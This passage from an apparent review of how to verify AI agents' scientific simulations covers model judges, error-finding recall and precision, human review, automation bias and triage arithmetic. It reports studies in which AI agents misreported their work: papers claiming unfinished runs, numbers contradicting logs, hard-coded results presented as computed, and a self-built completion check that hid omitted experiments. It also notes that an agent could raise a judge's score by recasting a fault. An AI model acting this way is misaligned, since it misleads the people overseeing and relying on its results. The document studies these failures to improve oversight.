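| Asset returns, required effect missing, model type stated | 90.5–92.6% |
| Asset returns, required effect missing, model type not stated | 83.8–86.9% |

The scores clearly separate the realistic simulations from the badly distorted ones, which any expert would probably also have rejected from the plots. In the last two rows, which are a harder test, the request required volatility to rise more after losses than after gains. This type of model can't reproduce that, but AutoCred still gave the model at least 83.8%. The score is a weighted average, so failing an item with a weight of 0.15 lowers the total by at most 15 percentage points, even if the result is useless without that item. A safer scheme would reject any result that failed an essential item.

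The score was higher when the description named the type of model, although the requirement and the missing effect were the same. Shrikant and colleagues consider the higher score correct because the description made clear that the requirement didn't fit the model. But the simulation is just as unsuitable for a user who needs the effect. An agent that describes its own simulation could raise the score in the same way by presenting a fault as a property of the model.

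The narrow ranges show only that the judge is consistent. Errors of scale are also hard to see in plots. The slab with a conductivity of 10 gives a smooth, symmetric curve that peaks in the middle, as the request implies, and only the numbers on the axis are different. Judges that read text also miss errors. In CFD Forge, a small model that was not given the check results accepted nearly all the planted faults.

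### Finding errors without too many false alarms

A model that searches for errors can report errors that don't exist. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examines a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The detailed search covered 659 papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, checked a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. The first was a paper's description of its simulated galaxies as matching observations, which Torrey considered perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and therefore not an error. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 were the model's own mistakes and that correcting them took up experts' time. A few cases can't establish the false-alarm rate, but they show that not all 872 are real errors.

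Even correct flags can be too numerous to help much. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the calculations in 4,452 published replication packages, which contain the data and code that accompany economics papers. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and someone still has to find out which discrepancies affect a conclusion.

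The most favourable results for automated checking come from research on public policy. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of known errors that a model finds, on papers with one error each. Recall rose from around 30% for the first reasoning models to about 83% for the best models of February 2026, about eighteen months later, and to 99% for Codex 5.6 Sol in July. Evidence from older models is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a current one will miss.

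A checker with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, accounts for these, but Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured it for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, and not for the model with 99% recall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 simulation results are wrong. A checker with 99% recall finds nearly all of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 correct results, it raises 95 false alarms, and only about a third of its flags are correct.

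Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, and multiple errors are likely to be common in long simulations. The models' confidence in their findings was too poorly calibrated to show when a person could safely skip the review.

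## What does human review add, and which results should people check?

A language model that looks for errors can find most of them but also raise many false alarms, so someone has to separate the real errors from the false alarms. Some questions about a result can't be answered from its files. The person who asked for the slab simulation knows whether 0.1 m is the whole thickness, whether the cooling holds both faces near 300 K, and whether an error of 1 K matters. But people also overlook errors, and they can't read everything.

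### Meaning, model and tolerance

While building a test for research agents, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) collected many examples of what experts add. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. Claude Opus 5 expanded each short proposal into a full task description and a grading rubric, and the scientists corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits.

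| Draft by the language model | Scientist's correction | What the expert supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of molecules contains the same five elements as the first | It contains only four of them | Intended meaning |
| Repeat the test procedure on three more metals | Fit a new interaction range and new coefficients for each metal | Suitability of the model |
| Succeed on the "vast majority" of five test functions | Succeed on at least four, with at most half the measurements | Tolerance |

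None of the three drafts would have caused a program to crash.

Human reviewers may catch errors that only a field's unwritten conventions reveal. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a test with five short programs, each containing one such bug. One program interpolated interest rates linearly, when the convention is to interpolate their logarithms. Language models reviewed it five times, and each time they flagged an assumption about sorting but declared the program correct. Detection across the experiment ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how easily the convention could be inferred from the code. Five programs are too few to estimate a general rate, but an engineer in the field would probably have recognised the interpolation error at once.

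### Errors that a finished paper doesn't show

Lee and colleagues gave the 15 problems to nine agents. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and each could restart its work up to five times. For every problem, an agent had to submit a paper with its code and logs. Nobody had published these studies, so there were no reference answers, and GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times against the scientists' conditions.

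None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity, meaning whether a reader can trust what the paper reports.

| Integrity failure | Papers, of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares against | 15 |
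| The code contains typed-in results presented as computed | 2 |

The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it did not meet every condition. But 104 papers would still have failed if they had only needed to meet 90% of the conditions.

Most of these defects can't be seen in the paper itself. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the grader's written reasons. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data, while the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Both claims are plausible, so a reader would need the logs to find the errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a related experiment on hidden flaws in automated research. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set, compared with 81.5% for audits that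 also used the files from the work.

An agent's own record of its checks can be misleading too. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had checked itself too leniently. In one of those 58, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list instead of from the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete and did not detect the omission.

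Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers, labelling 256 by hand in 18 submissions, and found 53 results without proper support. Only six of these had no suitable source in the agent's files. The other 47 were real values from the files that measured something other than what was reported, such as a standard deviation reported as an error, or a single run reported as an average. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a quantum circuit grew, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

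Searching the files for the reported number doesn't help much, because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a stricter program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same value in the files. It repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values and certifies the number only if the reported value matches better than all ten. Of 85 numbers it certified, 78 were supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were also fine.

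The figure of 114 depends on the grader, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents and had the best integrity score. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both graders found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so the ranking doesn't look like simple favouritism, though 30 papers are too few to rule that out. Lee and colleagues also compared the grading with the scientists' opinions. The two agreed on all 41 points that the scientists raised about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but on only 64% of the points that the rubrics covered about scientific quality and impact. The scientists had received the papers to read, whereas the integrity verdicts rest on the code and logs, so this comparison does little to test those verdicts.

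### What reviewers overlook

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials of peer review, expert reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors deliberately inserted into a manuscript, and that training them helped little.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) directly tested how people supervise an agent. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct output, a visible failure or a silent defect. The researchers recorded what the participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. For the slab, confirming that the program runs and draws a smooth curve would be a generic check, while changing the conductivity to see whether the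 temperature rise responds would be a diagnostic one.

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from scientists who had used AI to write code. In 52.8% of the accounts, the scientist ran the code to see whether it was acceptable. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. They may have done more checks than they described in the survey, but the gap between running code and testing it is very large.

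Omissions are especially hard to notice. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed AI-written data analyses to ten people who worked in marketing or sales. Participants were warned that the analyses often contained mistakes and were offered a bonus for finding the most. Nobody noticed that one analysis lacked variables it should have included. The participants were not technical experts, but AI systems also struggle with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), several systems looked for 100 errors planted in research papers. All of them had trouble finding omissions, and there were seven errors that none of them found. The error in the slab with an insulated face is also an omission, because a line is missing.

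People and language models tend to miss different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes bugs in statistical analyses that an AI reviewer raised and human reviewers did not. One analysis ran its main algorithm on simulated data instead of the real data, and others loaded their data in reverse order. Human reviewers often don't look at the code. An expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find an error that, if real, invalidated a paper's core data. This suggests leaving the code mainly to programs and models, and asking people about meaning, physics and tolerance.

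A model's comments can also distract a person from what matters. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems with the reviews than without them, but they did not find a greater number of serious problems or save time.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists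 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The setting was artificial, and a real system might not be wrong in 30% of cases. An engineer who reviews simulations may still be in a worse position than the radiologists, who could see the evidence in the image, because an engineer can't judge a turbine temperature by looking at it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

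*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors caused by automation bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. In simulation, a reviewer would make the second error by skipping a suspicious result because every automatic check had passed.

One remedy is to have reviewers commit to an expected result before they see the agent's. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to work on a problem before seeing the AI's answer relied on it less, though this took more effort. An engineer could estimate the slab's temperature rise by hand, or at least write down a plausible range, before opening the agent's report. An engineer who had written down 10 to 15 K would then question a reported rise of 25 K.

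### Which results to review

Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 200 are wrong. A check flags 90% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones, so people review 180 wrong results and 80 right ones. The other 740 pass, and 20 of them (2.7%) are wrong.

The table shows what a second check adds if people review everything that either check flags.

| Checks | Results to review | Wrong results that pass |
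|---|---|---|
| One check | 260 | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Two independent checks of equal power | 350 | 2 of 650 (0.3%) |
| Two checks that flag exactly the same results | 260 | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Two checks that miss the same errors but raise independent false alarms | 332 | 20 of 668 (3.0%) |

In the last row, people review 72 more results and find no errors in them. A heat balance and a mesh study can both miss a wrong conductivity in a slab model, so comparing the input file with the request would add more than either check.

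Adding more models often helps less than one would hope. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine model judges shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. Combining different kinds of check can work better. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) put 65 planted defects through automatic tests and then a review by another agent, which together stopped 64. Without the review, most of the defects would have got into the code. The reviewing agent also rejected some of the 69 changes without planted defects, although most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses.

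So far the arithmetic assumes that people never miss an error in a flagged result. If N is the number of results, π the share that are wrong, s the share of wrong results that the checks flag, and r the share of those that reviewers recognise, then

wrong results accepted = Nπ(1 − sr).

If one check flags 90% of the errors and reviewers recognise 70% of those flagged, 200 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 74 wrong results are accepted. The check missed 20 of these, and reviewers approved the other 54. Adding an independent second check raises s from 0.9 to 0.99 and reduces the total to about 61. Keeping one check but helping reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged errors reduces it to 38. Once a check is fairly good, improving review can catch more errors than adding another check.

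Whether to review a particular result also depends on what a mistake would cost. If the result is wrong with probability p, a review costs c and an accepted error costs M, the review pays for itself when

p > c/(rM).

Suppose a review takes one hour and an accepted error causes 50 hours of later work. If reviewers recognise every error, review saves time when more than 2% of the results are wrong. The 740 results that passed the checks are then worth reviewing, because 2.7% of them are wrong. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, the limit rises to 4% and the passed results are not worth reviewing. For a calculation that decides whether a vessel can burst, the harm from an accepted error, M, is so large that someone should review the result even if it passes every check.

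The same reasoning applies to the tolerance of a check. Suppose an invented check has three settings. The loose one flags 70% of wrong results and 2% of right ones, the medium one 90% and 10%, and the strict one 98% and 40%. The table gives the total hours for 1,000 results at one hour per review, with the setting that has the lowest total in bold.

| Situation | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
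| 200 wrong, an accepted error costs 4 hours | 396 | **340** | 532 |
| 200 wrong, an accepted error costs 50 hours | 3,156 | 1,260 | **716** |
| 10 wrong, an accepted error costs 50 hours | 177 | **158** | 416 |
| 200 wrong, an accepted error costs 4 hours, reviewers recognise half | **676** | 700 | 924 |

A strict setting is better when errors would do a lot of damage, and a looser one is better when errors are rare or reviewers are inattentive, because an hour of reviewing then prevents less damage. The best setting depends on the project, so a threshold copied from an earlier one may be wrong even if the check itself hasn't changed.

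As agents improve, a larger share of flags are false alarms. If only 10 of 1,000 results are wrong, the medium setting raises 108 flags, and 99 of them are false. People who see mostly false alarms tend to start ignoring all of them, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. A check that worked well with last year's agents may need a setting that flags fewer results, or a program that rechecks flagged results before a person sees them.

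How much people have to review depends heavily on how well a system ranks its own results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's results and 29.6% of the other's.

Finally, a person should review a random sample of the results that passed, because the checks may all miss the same kind of error. In the example with 20 wrong results among 740, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong result, although the reviewer still has to recognise it. The sample also gives an estimate of how many errors get through, which the engineer needs for every calculation above.

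### What a flag should tell the reviewer

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. The scientists wanted to check more than the final answer, and several compared AI answers with the original publications. Ai2, which develops open models and research tools, concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. It groups the scientists' concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The 17 scientists came from Ai2's existing network and can't represent scientists as a whole. The interviews also record what scientists say they want, which may differ from what would help them find errors.

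A warning that only calls a result "suspicious" meets none of these wishes. For the slab with the insulated face, a useful flag could look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Failed | Left face is at 350 K, and the request says 300 K |
| Passed | Heat balance, mesh study |
| Not checked | Where the conductivity value came from, whether the heating is really uniform |
| Files | The request, the input file (which has no condition for the left face), the solver log and the temperatures from this run |
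| Question for the reviewer | Should the left face stay at 300 K? |

The entry listing what nobody checked guards against automation bias, because a list of passed checks alone looks more reassuring than it should. It also keeps an undecided check, like the inconclusive verdicts in CFD Forge, from being mistaken for a pass or a failure. The question for the reviewer identifies what only a person can settle. It should be neutral, because wording like "The agent probably forgot the left face" would invite the reviewer to agree.

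Reviewers need to check reported numbers against files from the same run, because agents in *Into the Unknown* often reported numbers from the wrong run. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers automatically, asks its reviewers to compare each manuscript with the code, experiment logs and raw output. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest having a program insert numbers into the report directly from the result files, which would prevent many of these mix-ups.

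Reviewers also need the files in a form they can use. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists use an agent on their own tissue images. All ten looked at images to assess its work, because they knew what the tissue should look like. None of the agent's 75 visualisations was interactive, and four of the biologists switched to a separate image viewer, 17 times in total. One needed 24 minutes to get a working view. An engineer checking a flow simulation will likewise want to open the computed field and move through it.

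In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Virk and Liu found that extra information can make errors harder to notice. One of their analyses was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in ordinary text, eight of nine did when the analysis appeared as separate steps, and only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. The groups were very small, but the results are a reason to keep a flag short and to put the failed comparison first.

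### What engineering standards ask for

Engineers had rules for reporting doubtful simulations long before agents began writing them. NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations (revision B, 2024), bases the amount of scrutiny on the consequences of the decision and how much the decision depends on the simulation. Together, these factors correspond to the cost M in the triage calculation. Along with a best estimate, analysts must give decision-makers its uncertainty, an assessment of the simulation's credibility, and warnings about matters such as violated assumptions or unmet acceptance criteria.

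ASME V&V 20, a standard for fluid flow and heat transfer that dates from 2009 and was reaffirmed in 2021, covers the comparison with an experiment. It starts from the difference between the simulated value S and the measured value D,

E = S − D,

and combines the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

The error of the physical model then lies roughly between E − u_val and E + u_val. Suppose the measured rise in a real plate is 13.4 K and the simulation gives 12.5 K, so E is −0.9 K. With uncertainties of 0.01 K from the mesh, 0.6 K from the conductivity and 0.3 K from the thermometer, u_val is about 0.7 K. The model therefore seems to underestimate the rise by between 0.2 and 1.6 K, perhaps because the faces get slightly warmer than 300 K. A more accurate value for the conductivity would narrow this range far more than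 a finer mesh would.

For a new design, an engineer can apply the calculation only to the nearest case that someone has measured. The calculation also doesn't determine whether an error of 1.6 K is acceptable, because that depends on what the plate is for.
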